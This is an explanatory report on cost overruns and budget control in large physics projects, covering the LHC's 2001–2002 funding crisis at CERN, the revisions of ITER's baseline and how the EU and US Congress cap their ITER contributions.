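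The managers brought their first proposals to the council in March 2002. According to CERN (2002), they would move 500 million francs from other work to the LHC, start the collider in 2007 and finish paying for it in 2010, without a rise in contributions. Maiani still urged the states to pay more for a few years so that CERN could finish paying in 2009 and keep some research on future accelerators. Only Switzerland offered to help, by paying 90 million francs early, over three years, and deducting the money from its later contributions. The council released 20 million of the frozen 53 million so that the laboratory could run normally until June.

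Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002) reported that about 1,200 staff demonstrated during the March meetings. They blamed the management and wanted the member states to pay part of the bill. Halliday thought the managers had not tried hard enough. He estimated that their proposed savings were only a third to a half of what CERN would need to complete the LHC on schedule.

In June the reviewers delivered their final report. They thought the collider's design was excellent and expected it to meet its specifications. They attributed the crisis to "serious weaknesses" in cost awareness and control, contract management and financial reporting (quoted in CERN, 2002). They made about twenty recommendations, which the council accepted.

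One recommendation was to introduce earned value reporting, which compares spending with the planned value of the work completed. Suppose CERN plans to spend 100 million francs on magnets by June and spends that amount, but completes only 80 million francs' worth of the planned work. An ordinary budget report would show spending on plan, but an earned value report would show that the work had cost 20 million francs more than planned, so managers could look for the cause long before the money ran out. Another recommendation was to combine staff and material costs in the same accounts.

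The council then released the remaining 33 million francs, which it had withheld until it saw a credible plan, although that plan did not yet have a final budget. It also approved a spending figure of 1,217 million for 2003. It told the managers to write a timetable for the reforms by September and a replacement for the LHC's 1996 financial framework by December (CERN, 2002), and set up a group to make proposals for an independent audit committee.

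The council unanimously endorsed that budget on 13 December 2002, as part of a Baseline Plan for 2003 to 2010. The plan set a total budget for building the LHC and another for CERN's share of the detectors, both including staff costs and a contingency, and scheduled the collider to start in April 2007 (CERN, 2002). This rebaselining gave the states a more complete baseline than they had in 1996. However, the two baselines are hard to compare, because much of any difference between their totals would come from including staff costs and a contingency.

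At the same meeting the council chose Aymar to succeed Maiani from January 2004. Aymar had led the criticism of CERN's cost control, and would now have to carry out the reforms.

Five days later the European Investment Bank announced a loan of 300 million euros for the final phase of construction. CERN (2002) noted that in 1996 the council had foreseen a loan. Maiani's lecture slides give an interest rate of 4% and a repayment deadline of 2010.

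### Who paid for the overrun?

Most of the money came from CERN's other programmes and from the budgets of later years. The first cuts saved 187 million francs, leaving 740 million to find. Maiani's slides give very rough figures of 300 million from further savings and 400 million from extending payment to 2010, which together nearly cover that amount. The first cuts and the further savings add up to close to the 500 million that CERN said it would redirect to the LHC. By these figures, cuts elsewhere covered slightly more than half of the bill.

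The loan, worth roughly 440 million francs at 2002 exchange rates, allowed CERN to pay contractors during construction, before the members' contributions arrived. At 4%, interest added about 12 million euros to the cost for each year that the whole sum was outstanding.

The states did not have to contribute more to cover the overrun, since the Swiss money was only an advance. They also did not reduce the collider's scope. The task forces were meant partly to find the point where further savings would start to damage the LHC itself, and the managers planned to stop before reaching it.

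The later start date had more than one cause. In December 2001, Maiani told Physics Today that he would not accept a delay to ease the financial situation. Slow magnet production then moved the start to 2007 anyway, which saved money on computing. By May 2002, he was listing the postponement among the ways of finding resources for the project (Maiani 2002, *Changing the culture of big science*).

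Physicists whose work did not depend on the LHC lost the most. CERN's two main older accelerators, the Proton Synchrotron and the Super Proton Synchrotron, supplied particle beams to many smaller experiments, and both were to shut down for all of 2005. The managers also proposed to cut the existing accelerators' running time by up to 30% a year until the LHC started, according to CERN Courier's *CERN prepares to focus on the LHC* (2002). They planned to spend less on fellowships for young scientists and on visiting researchers. Work on CLIC, a possible successor to the LHC, would continue at a minimal level, and other accelerator research would shrink. French and Swiss unions protested because CERN also intended to save on contracts with local firms.

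Some of the scientists who lost out accepted the reasoning. Rolf Landua, who worked on antimatter, told Physics Today that CERN had no future if it did not get the LHC going, and hoped to keep a small group alive in the meantime. The theorist Alvaro De Rújula thought that cutting both research and development might be suicidal. Friedrich Dydak, another CERN physicist, said only half of particle physicists wanted to work on the LHC. He would have accepted a later start in exchange for a better programme before it, and saw little scientific reason to hurry because the LHC had no competitor.

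The reviewers sided with the managers, saying that CERN had to accept the loss of other research in order to have the collider. The council agreed. The member states had already ruled out paying more, so either the LHC or CERN's other work had to suffer.

### Who was to blame?

Maiani argued that an overrun of 18% was not excessive for a machine of this complexity. The percentage was comparable to LEP's, but the LHC cost three times as much as LEP. He concluded that big projects should measure their contingency in absolute amounts instead of percentages.

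The LHC's 18% overrun was harder to absorb partly because the project was so large relative to CERN's income. It came to 480 million francs, almost half the laboratory's annual budget of about 1,000 million. On a project a third of the size, the same percentage would have been 160 million, which CERN could probably have absorbed over several years. A percentage limit does not account for this difference. If the council had set one at 20%, the managers could have overspent by up to 520 million francs without triggering it.

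Cashmore blamed the lack of a contingency reserve. He told Physics World that planners in the United States would have added 40% to the base price. For the LHC that would have been 1,040 million francs, more than the entire shortfall. But the reserve would have raised the collider's price to 3,640 million francs at a meeting where Germany and Britain wanted to pay less, and the council might not have approved it.

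Halliday and Schunck blamed the managers. Schunck said they had not taken the tight budget seriously enough, and cited the new programmes they had started as proof. Halliday's example was a beam that would send neutrinos from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. He doubted that CERN had ever had the money or the people for it, and complained that CERN had funded a lower priority while asking for more money for the LHC. The neutrino beam survived the cuts, and at the end of 2002 it was still on course to start in 2006.

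In its interim report, Aymar's committee traced the problems to the 9.3% cut. Aymar said CERN had not realistically accounted for the cut's consequences. He later named two main causes: staff wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and were not really conscious of cost, and CERN had not given the LHC the priority it needed after 1996, partly because LEP and other experiments were going so well.

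Maiani eventually accepted much of this. In *The LHC Timeline* he admits that he and his colleagues had tended, at least unconsciously, to blame the council for the 1996 cut and expect it to restore the money. He later decided this was wrong, because CERN had agreed to build the collider within that budget.

The states share responsibility for approving a new kind of machine with no reserve, since their own delegates had pointed out that there was none. That decision explains why CERN had no money for a problem with the magnets, but not why the council learned of the problem so late. The 1999 bids were twice the planned price, an early sign that the most important part of the budget might be wrong, yet a year and a half later the managers were still reporting that orders were within budget.

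An overrun threshold alone would not have corrected this, because it would have depended on estimates from managers whose method was to enter 80 when engineers asked for 100. Without an outside check of the figures, a 20% limit would probably not have been triggered until the autumn of 2001, when CERN had already awarded most of the contracts.

### Completion and the high-luminosity upgrade

The first beams circulated in the LHC on 10 September 2008, about seventeen months after the date in the Baseline Plan. An accident later that month damaged the machine, and CERN had to return 53 repaired magnets to the tunnel. Experiments did not have useful beams until 2010. Maiani attributes about a year and a half of delay to the magnets' coolant supply system and another year and a half to the accident.

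ThePricer, a website about prices, puts the final cost to CERN at about 4,332 million francs, a figure it attributes to the laboratory's public accounts. This includes research and development, testing and CERN's share of the detectors and computing, so it covers more than the 2,600 million approved in 1996. Comparing the two directly would give an increase of 67% and repeat the confusion of 2001.

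CERN is preparing the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that will produce many more collisions. It is due to operate from 2030 to 2041, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*. Outside specialists on the CERN Machine Advisory Committee review the upgrade's cost and schedule as work proceeds. At their second review, in October 2016, they considered whether managers were tracing and validating changes properly, whether they were handling risk at the right level, and whether cost and schedule still fitted the project's original intent. The reviewers gave their findings orally by the end of the third day, the chair was to present them to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, and a written report was to follow within four weeks (CERN, 2016).

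The CERN Council recorded that it has also heard the conclusions of a 2025 review. This gives delegates a second opinion on the managers' estimates, something they lacked before September 2001. If the cost rises, the council still has to respond through its ordinary budgets and plans. In June 2025 it approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 whose highest priority was securing the resources to finish the upgrade and related work (Gianotti, 2025, *News from the June 2025 CERN Council Session*).

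In its revised budget for 2025, CERN expected a deficit of 36.5 million francs, but it ended the year with a surplus of 39.9 million. In *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*, Brouwer (2026) attributed most of the difference to delays to the upgrade and to maintenance of existing equipment. CERN moved that work to 2026 and later years and will still have to pay for it then.

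## How and why has ITER's baseline been revised?

ITER's members at the time agreed on a construction cost in 2001. The project was still only a design in 2002, when its director, Robert Aymar, reviewed the LHC's finances. ITER has since replaced the 2001 baseline three times, in 2010, 2016 and 2024, and the planned start of operations has slipped from 2018 to 2034.

ITER's schedules have two main milestones. The first is the start of operations, when the machine produces its first plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The second is the switch to deuterium-tritium fuel, a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen. ITER needs this fuel to reach its goal of producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

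| Baseline | Published cost | First operation | Deuterium-tritium | What the council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | €5.9 billion for construction, whole project | 2018 | Not given | Members agreed it before the council existed |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion until 2020, Europe only | 2020 | Not given | Adopted it |
| 2016 | €12 billion for construction, Europe only | 2025 | 2035 | Approved the schedule, and the cost ad referendum |
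| 2024 | About €5 billion more than before | 2034 | 2039 | Endorsed the overall approach |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the whole project, the next two cover only Europe, and the last is an increase rather than a total. The first three are in 2008 prices. Most information on the first three baselines comes from the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017), which gives no deuterium-tritium date for the 2001 or 2010 baselines. Nuclear Engineering International gives 2018 as the original date for first plasma.

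### Why ITER has no single price

Most contributions to ITER are in kind, so each member has a domestic agency that orders the parts that member promised to supply. Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona.

To compare these contributions, ITER values each part in its own currency, the ITER Unit of Account. One unit is worth 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 prices, which the Commission converted to 1,690.12 euros for 2016. An agency earns a part's units as it reaches milestones and ITER verifies the documents. According to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), an agency has to earn the full value of each part regardless of what the work costs.

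Suppose a magnet is valued at 10,000 units, or about 17 million euros at the 2016 rate. An agency that supplies the magnet earns 10,000 units and meets its obligations in full, whether it pays its contractor 40 million euros or 12 million.

This spares the members from auditing one another or arguing about exchange rates and wages. But because members don't have to report what they paid, ITER can't calculate the machine's real cost.

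Almost all of the increase in Europe's construction costs was in the parts it supplies. In the 2001 estimate, Europe was to supply parts costing about 1.7 billion euros and pay about 1 billion in cash. In the Commission's reconstruction of the 2010 baseline, the cash is still about 1 billion, but the parts cost 4.9 billion. Their value in ITER units did not have to change, so an overrun threshold based on cash or on ITER units would have missed almost the whole increase.

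Published totals for ITER vary widely as a result. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the whole project at 22 billion euros. Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at 25.8 billion euros. The two figures must use different prices or cover different costs.

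Another approach is to scale up from Europe's costs. Europe supplies five-elevenths of the construction value, so a European cost of 12 billion euros would suggest a total of about 26 billion. This assumes that every member pays as much as Europe per unit of construction value, but there is no reason to expect that, because wages and industries differ greatly across the seven economies.

### 2001 to 2010: a higher price for an unfinished design

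The 2001 estimate helped the members agree on a design and divide up the parts. Soon after the project started in 2007, the estimate proved inaccurate. In 2010 the ITER Council adopted a new baseline with much higher costs and first plasma planned for 2020.

Europe's governments capped their spending until 2020 at 6.6 billion euros, which includes Fusion for Energy's running costs and some related research. Excluding those items, Europe's construction costs had risen from 2.7 billion to 5.9 billion euros, about as much as the 2001 estimate for building the entire machine.

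A cost increase of about 120% is six times the threshold at which ESA members may leave a programme, but no ITER member could give notice of withdrawal before 2017.

The year before, Fusion for Energy's governing board had ordered an internal review, which found that the agency had too little project culture and industrial expertise. The review covered only this one member's agency, not ITER's cost estimate. The Commission later acknowledged that the 2010 estimates were based on an immature design and on assumptions that were not robust enough. The new baseline's price was more realistic, but the machine's design was still changing.

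ITER was running late again by 2012. In 2014, the European auditors found it at least 30 months behind schedule, according to Research Professional News' *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase* (2014). They considered the schedule unrealistic and saw a significant risk that construction would cost more than 6.6 billion euros.

### 2016: new management and an old date

Many of the extra costs came from design changes. When the ITER Organization, the project's central body, changed the design of a part, the domestic agency supplying it had to pay for the change. The managers who ordered changes therefore bore little of the cost.

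The buildings were affected most because Europe was constructing the complex that houses the reactor while engineers were still changing the equipment that had to fit inside it. Safety requirements also became stricter after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In December 2015, Fusion for Energy estimated the overruns on its contributions at more than 2 billion euros.

The ITER Agreement requires the council to have the project's management assessed every two years. The 2013 assessment criticised the ITER Organization's top leadership and recommended replacing the director-general early, simplifying decisions and building a stronger project culture. A new director-general took office in March 2015.

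The new director-general gained authority over all technical decisions and set up joint teams with the domestic agencies. The number of deputy directors-general fell from seven, one from each member, to two. The council also adopted rules for a Reserve Fund, which compensates the agencies when the ITER Organization changes a design. The members pay into the fund in cash according to their shares, and the director-general manages it. Design changes now use up money that the director-general controls, which is a reason to order fewer of them.

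In November 2015 the ITER Organization proposed a new schedule that delayed first plasma by five years, to December 2025. It also wanted more cash and twice as many staff. The council rejected the proposal and approved only a working schedule for 2016 and 2017, with milestones for checking progress. Greens/EFA's *ITER nuclear fusion project* (2015), a press release from a group in the European Parliament, wrongly said the council had adopted a plan with more delays and higher costs. The group wanted the EU to suspend its support and put the project's cost at three times its original budget.

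The council then ordered an independent review. In April 2016 the reviewers reported that the proposed schedule was logically ordered, the resource estimates were generally credible and most of the requests for staff were justified. But the reviewers could not have confidence in the plan because neither the schedule nor the cost estimate included any contingency. They recommended building the machine in stages and concentrating on first plasma.

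In June 2016, the ITER Organization proposed a revised schedule that kept the same date for first plasma, December 2025. To stay within the members' budgets, it postponed the parts that the machine didn't need for that first test. Deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2035. The Commission described December 2025 as the earliest technically achievable date, provided that ITER could deal with every risk.

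The revised schedule still had no explicit reserve of time. The council's own reviewers had criticised much the same weakness two months before the council accepted the schedule. In January 2017 a review by the US Department of Energy confirmed that the schedule should have a 24-month reserve, but ITER planned to reduce the risks one by one instead. The schedule left no room for a serious manufacturing fault, although a tight date can keep pressure on suppliers.

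The council approved the new schedule at its meetings in June and November 2016, and approved the costs ad referendum, meaning subject to confirmation by the members' governments. The Commission expected the members to approve a formal baseline at a later meeting, probably in 2017 and at ministerial level. The November proposal had a complete cost estimate only up to first plasma, planned for 2025, and its costs for 2026 to 2035 were indicative.

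Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* put Europe's construction bill at 12 billion euros excluding contingency, 5.4 billion more than in 2010. The Commission thought a contingency reserve of 10% to 20% would be appropriate, which would have added 1.2 to 2.4 billion euros. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (2018) gave the increase since 2010 as 82%.

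### 2024: defects and a different plan

ITER's vacuum vessel is the doughnut-shaped steel chamber that will hold the plasma. Workers must weld it together from nine sectors. In May 2022 a crew lowered the first sector, already fitted with its magnets and thermal shield, into the assembly pit.

Engineers then decided that the edges of the sectors did not match well enough to weld safely in place. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gaps and misalignments reached two centimetres. Chlorine residues from manufacturing had also corroded the cooling pipes on the thermal shields, causing cracks and helium leaks. Workers had to lift the module out again, take it apart and replace about 23 kilometres of pipe.

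The pandemic caused further delays, as did a dispute with the French nuclear regulator, which had demanded a pause in construction partly because of concerns about radiation on the site. Inflation was a smaller factor. Fusion for Energy estimated that supply problems during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had added 224 million euros, in 2008 values, to its expected final cost.

ITER's managers accepted some of the blame. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) lists "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for the new baseline. At a press conference in July 2024, director-general Pietro Barabaschi admitted that planning had been too optimistic and that ITER could have foreseen some of the manufacturing problems (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, 2024).

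At least one warning had come in 2016, when the council moved two of Europe's seven vacuum vessel sectors to Korea's agency because some of the European manufacturers had serious and prolonged problems. The move was meant to help the schedule, but it didn't solve the quality problems. Becoulet's list of sectors that needed repairs includes one at a European supplier and four that ITER had already received.

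The new plan skips the 2016 baseline's first milestone, a brief first-plasma test at less than 1% of the machine's full current. Years of further assembly would have followed the test, which Barabaschi called "really rather symbolic". ITER will now build a more complete machine before it begins 27 months of research in 2034. It plans to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 instead of 2033 and start deuterium-tritium operation in 2039 instead of 2035.

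The nine-year figure for the delay in first operation therefore comes from comparing two different events. For the experiments that matter most to scientists, the delay is three or four years. A disadvantage of the new sequence is that physicists will have no plasma until 2034, whereas the old one would have let them practise operating the machine between stages of assembly. ITER hopes to reduce the risk by testing some of the magnets at their operating temperature, about minus 269 degrees Celsius, before installation.

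Other changes are partly repairs and partly improvements, so not all of their cost is an overrun. The wall facing the plasma will be tungsten instead of beryllium, and the machine will have more heating power. It will also have a system to limit damage from disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the tungsten wall should cost more now but save money later by avoiding damage.

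Barabaschi put the extra cost at about 5 billion euros. The European auditors found that Europe's contribution alone had risen by 4.2 billion, or about 19%. If Europe paid its usual 45.6% of Barabaschi's figure, its share would be 2.3 billion. The two estimates may use different prices, or Barabaschi's may leave out some of what the members will spend on the parts they supply.

### Has the council approved the cost?

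ITER proposed the new baseline in June 2024, after experts had examined the faulty components but before the evaluation of its cost. The proposal still needed further evaluation and validation, including of the increased cost and the schedule (ITER, 2024). Meanwhile, the council let the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies use it as a working plan that year to manage their operations and monitor progress (ITER, 2024).

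In November 2024 the council endorsed the overall approach. It asked the ITER Organization to reduce risks and "optimize costs" by dividing the project into phases with gates between them. At the same meeting it approved a 2025 budget that already followed the new plan (ITER, 2024).

The council's later statements are about carrying out the plan and don't mention approval of its total cost. In June 2025 it reviewed the phased approach, and ITER was to continue with Phase 1, which lasts until the end of 2028 (ITER, 2025). It praised the project's performance against the baseline that November (ITER, 2025) and again expressed appreciation for the work under Baseline 2024 in June 2026 (ITER, 2026). Fusion for Energy's accounts, signed in May 2026, still described the baseline as "supported" by the council in 2024.

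There is no public record that the members had formally approved the cost by June 2026. The council usually meets again in November, but it is unclear what it decided in November 2026.

ITER had good reasons to start using the plan early. Nobody still intended to produce a first plasma in 2025, and pausing until every government approved a new total would have been expensive. Dividing the project into phases could also help governments that don't yet want to commit money for the late 2030s.

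However, the members' choices narrow while they wait. Annual budgets, unlike a new total, don't need unanimous approval, and each one that follows the new plan pays for more contracts and more assembly in the new sequence. If a government objects in 2028 to the extra 5 billion euros, ITER will already have followed the new plan for four years.

The gate at the end of Phase 1 could give the members useful control over the project if they receive a new estimate of the remaining cost and can still change later work. The council has not publicly explained what it will decide then, or what would happen if one member refused to continue.

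### Progress and a cash shortage in 2026

Assembly has gone well since the change of plan. Workers installed the first two repaired sector modules in April and June 2025. By July 2026 they had installed six of the nine, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In October the outlet reported that Europe had delivered its last sector (*Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

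The crew lowered the seventh module into place on 25 and 26 November. It was the first they had to fit between two others, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side at the tightest points. Voltgrid News reported that ITER was about six months ahead of schedule and expected to install the last two modules by spring 2027. Workers will then have to align and weld the sectors.

Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, has improved too. In 2025 it completed 91% of the milestones due, its best annual result so far. In June 2026 the ITER Council also welcomed the French regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from a set of pressure-equipment rules, which should save time and money.

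ITER measures its progress with two earned value indices. The schedule index divides the value of the completed work by the value of the work planned, and the cost index divides the value of the completed work by what it cost. In February 2025 Becoulet reported a schedule index of 0.99 and a cost index of 1.14 for 2024. ITER did slightly less work than planned, but every 100 euros it spent produced work budgeted at 114 euros. The council later reported that both indices were above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, so ITER may have revised the schedule figure.

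A high cost index can mean that managers are efficient or that the budget was generous. Some delegates seem to have wondered which was true of ITER. In *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (Renouveau & Démocratie, 2026), EU staff unions quoted draft minutes of the November 2025 council meeting. According to the minutes, the United States observed that ITER had done the planned work without using its contingency. Europe's delegation wanted ITER to disclose any unspent money and let the members decide together how to use it.

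Seven months later, the project was short of cash. According to the unions' letter, several members were expected to pay less than planned between 2026 and 2028. Barabaschi told staff in July 2026 that the council had agreed to plan for a shortfall of about 170 million euros a year, roughly a fifth of ITER's annual income.

ITER decided to postpone work on about twenty systems, which would cut its payments by around 200 million euros by the end of 2028. Barabaschi also expected to cut 6% to 8% of staff positions. ITER had 1,091 staff in March (ITER, 2026), so this would mean losing about 65 to 87 people. Managers said most of the postponed work would not delay the start of research, and that they might catch up before 2029. The unions doubted this, because the organisation was dismissing experienced people it would need when the work resumed.

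The unions were campaigning against the job cuts, and their letter gives two different accounts of how much the council had shortened the notice period. But the figures for the shortfall come from messages to staff, which the letter quotes in detail. The council didn't mention the shortfall or the job cuts in its public statement on its June meeting. In its 2024 statements it had thanked all the members for meeting their commitments in parts and in cash, but from 2025 it thanked them only for their support.

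The plan's good performance therefore did not guarantee that the members would pay for it. It is also unclear how the postponed work will affect the indices. If ITER moves a task to a later year and changes the schedule to match, the schedule index may stay above 1.0 even though the task is late under the original 2024 plan.

### Weak control or growing realism?

Critics can point out that three baselines failed in similar ways. Each began with an optimistic estimate, and each revision gave ITER a new starting point for measuring its progress. In late 2026 it was six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, but four years behind the 2016 baseline's date for deuterium-tritium operation. Praise for ITER's managers did not reliably indicate that their schedules would hold either. The 2015 assessment found that they had improved decision-making and met nearly all of their construction milestones, but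 the schedule they proposed the following year also failed.

ITER's defenders can answer that each revision corrected a real mistake. The 2010 baseline replaced a price everyone knew was too low. The reforms around the 2016 baseline replaced the leadership and made the ITER Organization face the cost of its own design changes. The council also rejected the first version of the 2016 baseline's schedule, which showed that it could say no.

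The council's refusal gave the members a plan that fitted their budgets until 2020, but largely because ITER moved expensive parts to later years. The date for first plasma did not change, and the schedule still had no time reserve to absorb a serious problem.

The evidence of growing realism is stronger for the 2024 baseline. ITER gave up a symbolic milestone that was distorting the order of assembly, added tests to find faults before installation and, judging by the draft minutes, included a contingency. It has also kept to the new schedule for two years, although the baseline figures already allowed for the known defects.

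Better management by the ITER Organization doesn't necessarily give the members more control over the cost. The members have let the new plan go ahead without publicly accepting its price, and the largest cuts since then came from a lack of cash. The assembly team installed the sector modules early, which is good evidence that it can keep to a schedule. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the plan, because nobody has yet welded the nine sectors together or cooled the complete set of magnets.

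## How do the EU and the United States limit what they pay for ITER?

In June 2024 the ITER Council told managers to start working to the new plan "without prejudice to the overall cost and annual budgetary procedures", which left the cost unsettled. The members also have to secure the money at home, where other bodies set their own limits. In the EU, ministers set a ceiling for several years at a time, while the US Congress votes on ITER's funding every year.

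### How European money reaches ITER

The EU takes part in ITER through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, a separate legal body with the same member states. The European Commission represents Euratom on the ITER Council. The EU Council, where national ministers meet, sets the most Euratom may contribute in each budget period. The Commission transfers the money to Fusion for Energy, which orders parts from European companies and pays Europe's cash share to the ITER Organization.

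About 80% of the agency's income comes from Euratom and 20% from France, the host country, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). Other member states pay small membership fees towards its running costs.

This arrangement let Britain withdraw from ITER, which the ITER treaty doesn't allow Euratom itself to do. Britain left Euratom and Fusion for Energy in January 2020, and in 2023 it chose to pursue its own fusion strategy instead of rejoining the programme. Europe's share of ITER stayed the same, so the remaining countries have to cover it.

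The European Parliament has less influence. It can give an opinion on the EU Council's decision about ITER's funding, but it cannot amend or block it. It also has a say in the annual budget and votes each year on whether to grant discharge, a formal approval of how EU bodies spent their money. In April 2016 its budgetary control committee voted unanimously against recommending discharge for the ITER budget line, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016). The vote embarrassed the Commission, but discharge only covers money that has already been spent.

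### The EU's ceilings

The EU has repeatedly approved less than the official estimate of what ITER needed.

| Period | Estimated need | Ceiling | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2020 | €7.2 billion | €6.6 billion | 2008 |
| 2014–2020, Euratom only | Not given | €2.7 billion | 2011 |
| 2021–2027, Euratom only | €6.1 billion | €5.6 billion, later reduced | Current |
| 2028–2032, Euratom only | €5.8 billion proposed | Not yet agreed in mid-2026 | Current |

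The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Decision 2007/198/Euratom* (2013). In March 2010 the EU agency Fusion for Energy estimated that Europe's contribution would cost 7.2 billion euros until 2020. In July the EU Council capped it at 6.6 billion, about 8% less. The Council also required the agency to report every year on a plan to contain costs, and the agency appointed an independent expert to give ministers a second opinion. These conditions have outlasted the cap, and Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) still cites the ministers' 2010 conclusions as a reason for publishing the report.

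For 2014 to 2020, EU leaders set a maximum for ITER in the EU's long-term budget. This gave other programmes some protection, because if ITER needed more, the Commission could not simply take the difference from the rest of the research budget. Governments would have had to raise the limit or find the money elsewhere. The Commission noted that individual member states could contribute voluntarily to extra costs.

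However, each ceiling limits spending in a set period, not the total cost of the machine. The 6.6 billion cap covered spending only until 2020, while the 2016 estimate for Europe's construction costs was 12 billion at the same prices. A project can therefore stay under every ceiling while its total cost rises, as long as it moves enough work into the next period.

The ministers also kept their approval of the plan separate from their promise to pay for it. In April 2018 they authorised the Commission to accept the 2016 baseline on Euratom's behalf, but said only that they would try to provide the money within the limits of the next long-term budget, which did not exist yet. The European Commission (2018), in a later proposal with the same title as the one from 2013, estimated the need for 2021 to 2027 at about 6.1 billion euros, without contingency. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fusion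 energy*, the ministers eventually agreed on 5.61 billion, again about 8% less than the estimate.

Fusion for Energy reports that the EU cut its funding for 2023, 2024 and 2025 by a total of 1,052 million euros, or 18.9% of its seven-year allocation. The agency doesn't expect to get this money back before the end of 2027. After the cuts, Euratom's contribution for the seven years is about a quarter below what the Commission estimated in 2018.

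At least some of these cuts may have resulted from ITER's delays rather than caused them. The auditors found that Fusion for Energy had committed only 70% of its available budget in 2023, and a finance ministry has good reason to reduce the next instalment when money goes unspent. The agency committed 91% in 2024, so this explanation is weaker for the later cuts.

The Commission published its promised interim evaluation of the spending on 1 October 2026 (InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación intermedia Empresa Común Europea para el ITER* (2026)), with fifteen months of the seven years left. That was too late for the findings to change much of the spending, but they could still influence the next budget.

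### What the auditors found in 2025

In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that Fusion for Energy estimated the cost of Europe's obligations at 25.8 billion euros, up from 21.6 billion, both at 2024 prices. Euratom and France would have to contribute about 4.2 billion euros more. The estimate includes money already spent, and it covers some of ITER's operation and other fusion projects as well as construction.

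The increase appeared in a single year but had been building up for longer. A year earlier, the auditors had found the agency's estimate substantially too low because it still relied on milestones and costs from 2016. It was already clear that ITER would miss those milestones. When Fusion for Energy adopted the new plan's assumptions, several years of cost increases entered its accounts at once. An overrun threshold based on those accounts would have triggered years after the problems began.

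The auditors accepted that the old baseline had to change, but objected that the agency's risk register did not adequately show the new plan's risks, including the risk that neither future EU budgets nor France could sustain the higher contributions.

They also found legal problems with the new dates. ITER is now due to finish its work in 2059, but the ITER Agreement expires in 2042 and the ITER Council can extend it by only ten years, to 2052. Under a French decree, the reactor must be operating before April 2037 unless France grants more time. It is scheduled to start in 2034, which leaves less than three years for further delay. These deadlines could give governments another chance to renegotiate, whether or not the project is over budget.

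Fusion for Energy acknowledged the risks and said it was working to show them properly in its risk register. It also defended the new plan in a written reply quoted in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, saying that the tungsten wall and the redesigned buildings for handling radioactive parts would make safety easier to demonstrate and reduce some important costs. That may be true over the machine's lifetime, but finance ministries still have to find more money before 2034.

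The estimate has since risen again, to 27.6 billion euros at the end of 2025, partly because the agency now uses 2025 prices. In constant 2008 prices, it rose by about 0.9 billion. The new baseline accounts for about 0.4 billion of this. Most of the rest comes from a building for maintenance and radioactive waste and a separate facility for testing fusion materials.

Fusion for Energy has already committed 13.6 billion of the 27.6 billion. The other 14 billion is not yet under contract, but ministers have little choice about spending most of it, because Europe can't withdraw from ITER and has promised to deliver specific parts whatever they cost. Ministers can still control when they pay.

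### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

In September 2025 the Commission proposed 5.8 billion euros for ITER, out of almost 6.7 billion for Euratom's whole research programme until 2032 (Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to increase EU support for civil nuclear research*). That averages 1.16 billion a year, compared with the 0.8 billion a year originally approved for 2021 to 2027.

The proposal would also change how other research is protected from ITER's cost overruns. In 2013 the Commission moved ITER's funding out of the Euratom research programme, partly because the Euratom Treaty limits such programmes to five years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025) would put ITER and the other research back into one budget. ITER would take about 87% of it, leaving roughly €0.9 billion for nuclear safety, waste,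 medical uses and other fusion research. If ITER needed 10% more and ministers took the money from this budget, the other research would lose almost two-thirds of its funding.

The EU Council has to adopt the programme unanimously, so any of the 27 member states can block it. This is a stricter rule than the ITER Council applies to its own annual budgets. The Commission expects to make its funding proposal for 2033 and 2034 in early 2032, two years before the machine is due to start, which would give ministers another chance to question the cost. Most of the machine will be built by then, so they are more likely to delay payments than to refuse them.

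The EU was still preparing its long-term budget in July 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). ITER will have more competition for fusion money. Feore reports that in December 2026 the Commission announced plans for two pilot facilities and a partnership with industry. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, conceded that even doubling Euratom's budget would not be enough for the EU's plans to commercialise fusion.

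### Congress and the threat to leave

The Department of Energy manages the American contribution to ITER, but Congress decides each year how much the department may spend.

When the ITER Agreement was signed in 2006, the US Department of Energy expected to pay about 1.1 billion dollars. In June 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the estimate had grown to 4 billion. The department could not set a firm baseline because its costs depended on an international schedule that it only partly controlled. To contain costs, it had planned to spend no more than 225 million dollars a year.

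The US Senate's draft budget for 2016 contained nothing for ITER, while the House of Representatives wanted to continue funding it. Their compromise gave ITER 115 million dollars and ordered the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, to recommend by May 2016 whether the United States should stay in the project. Moniz recommended staying until 2018 and then deciding again, provided that ITER's management kept improving. The Senate still voted for no funding for 2017, but the final budget gave the project 50 million dollars, less than half of what the administration had requested.

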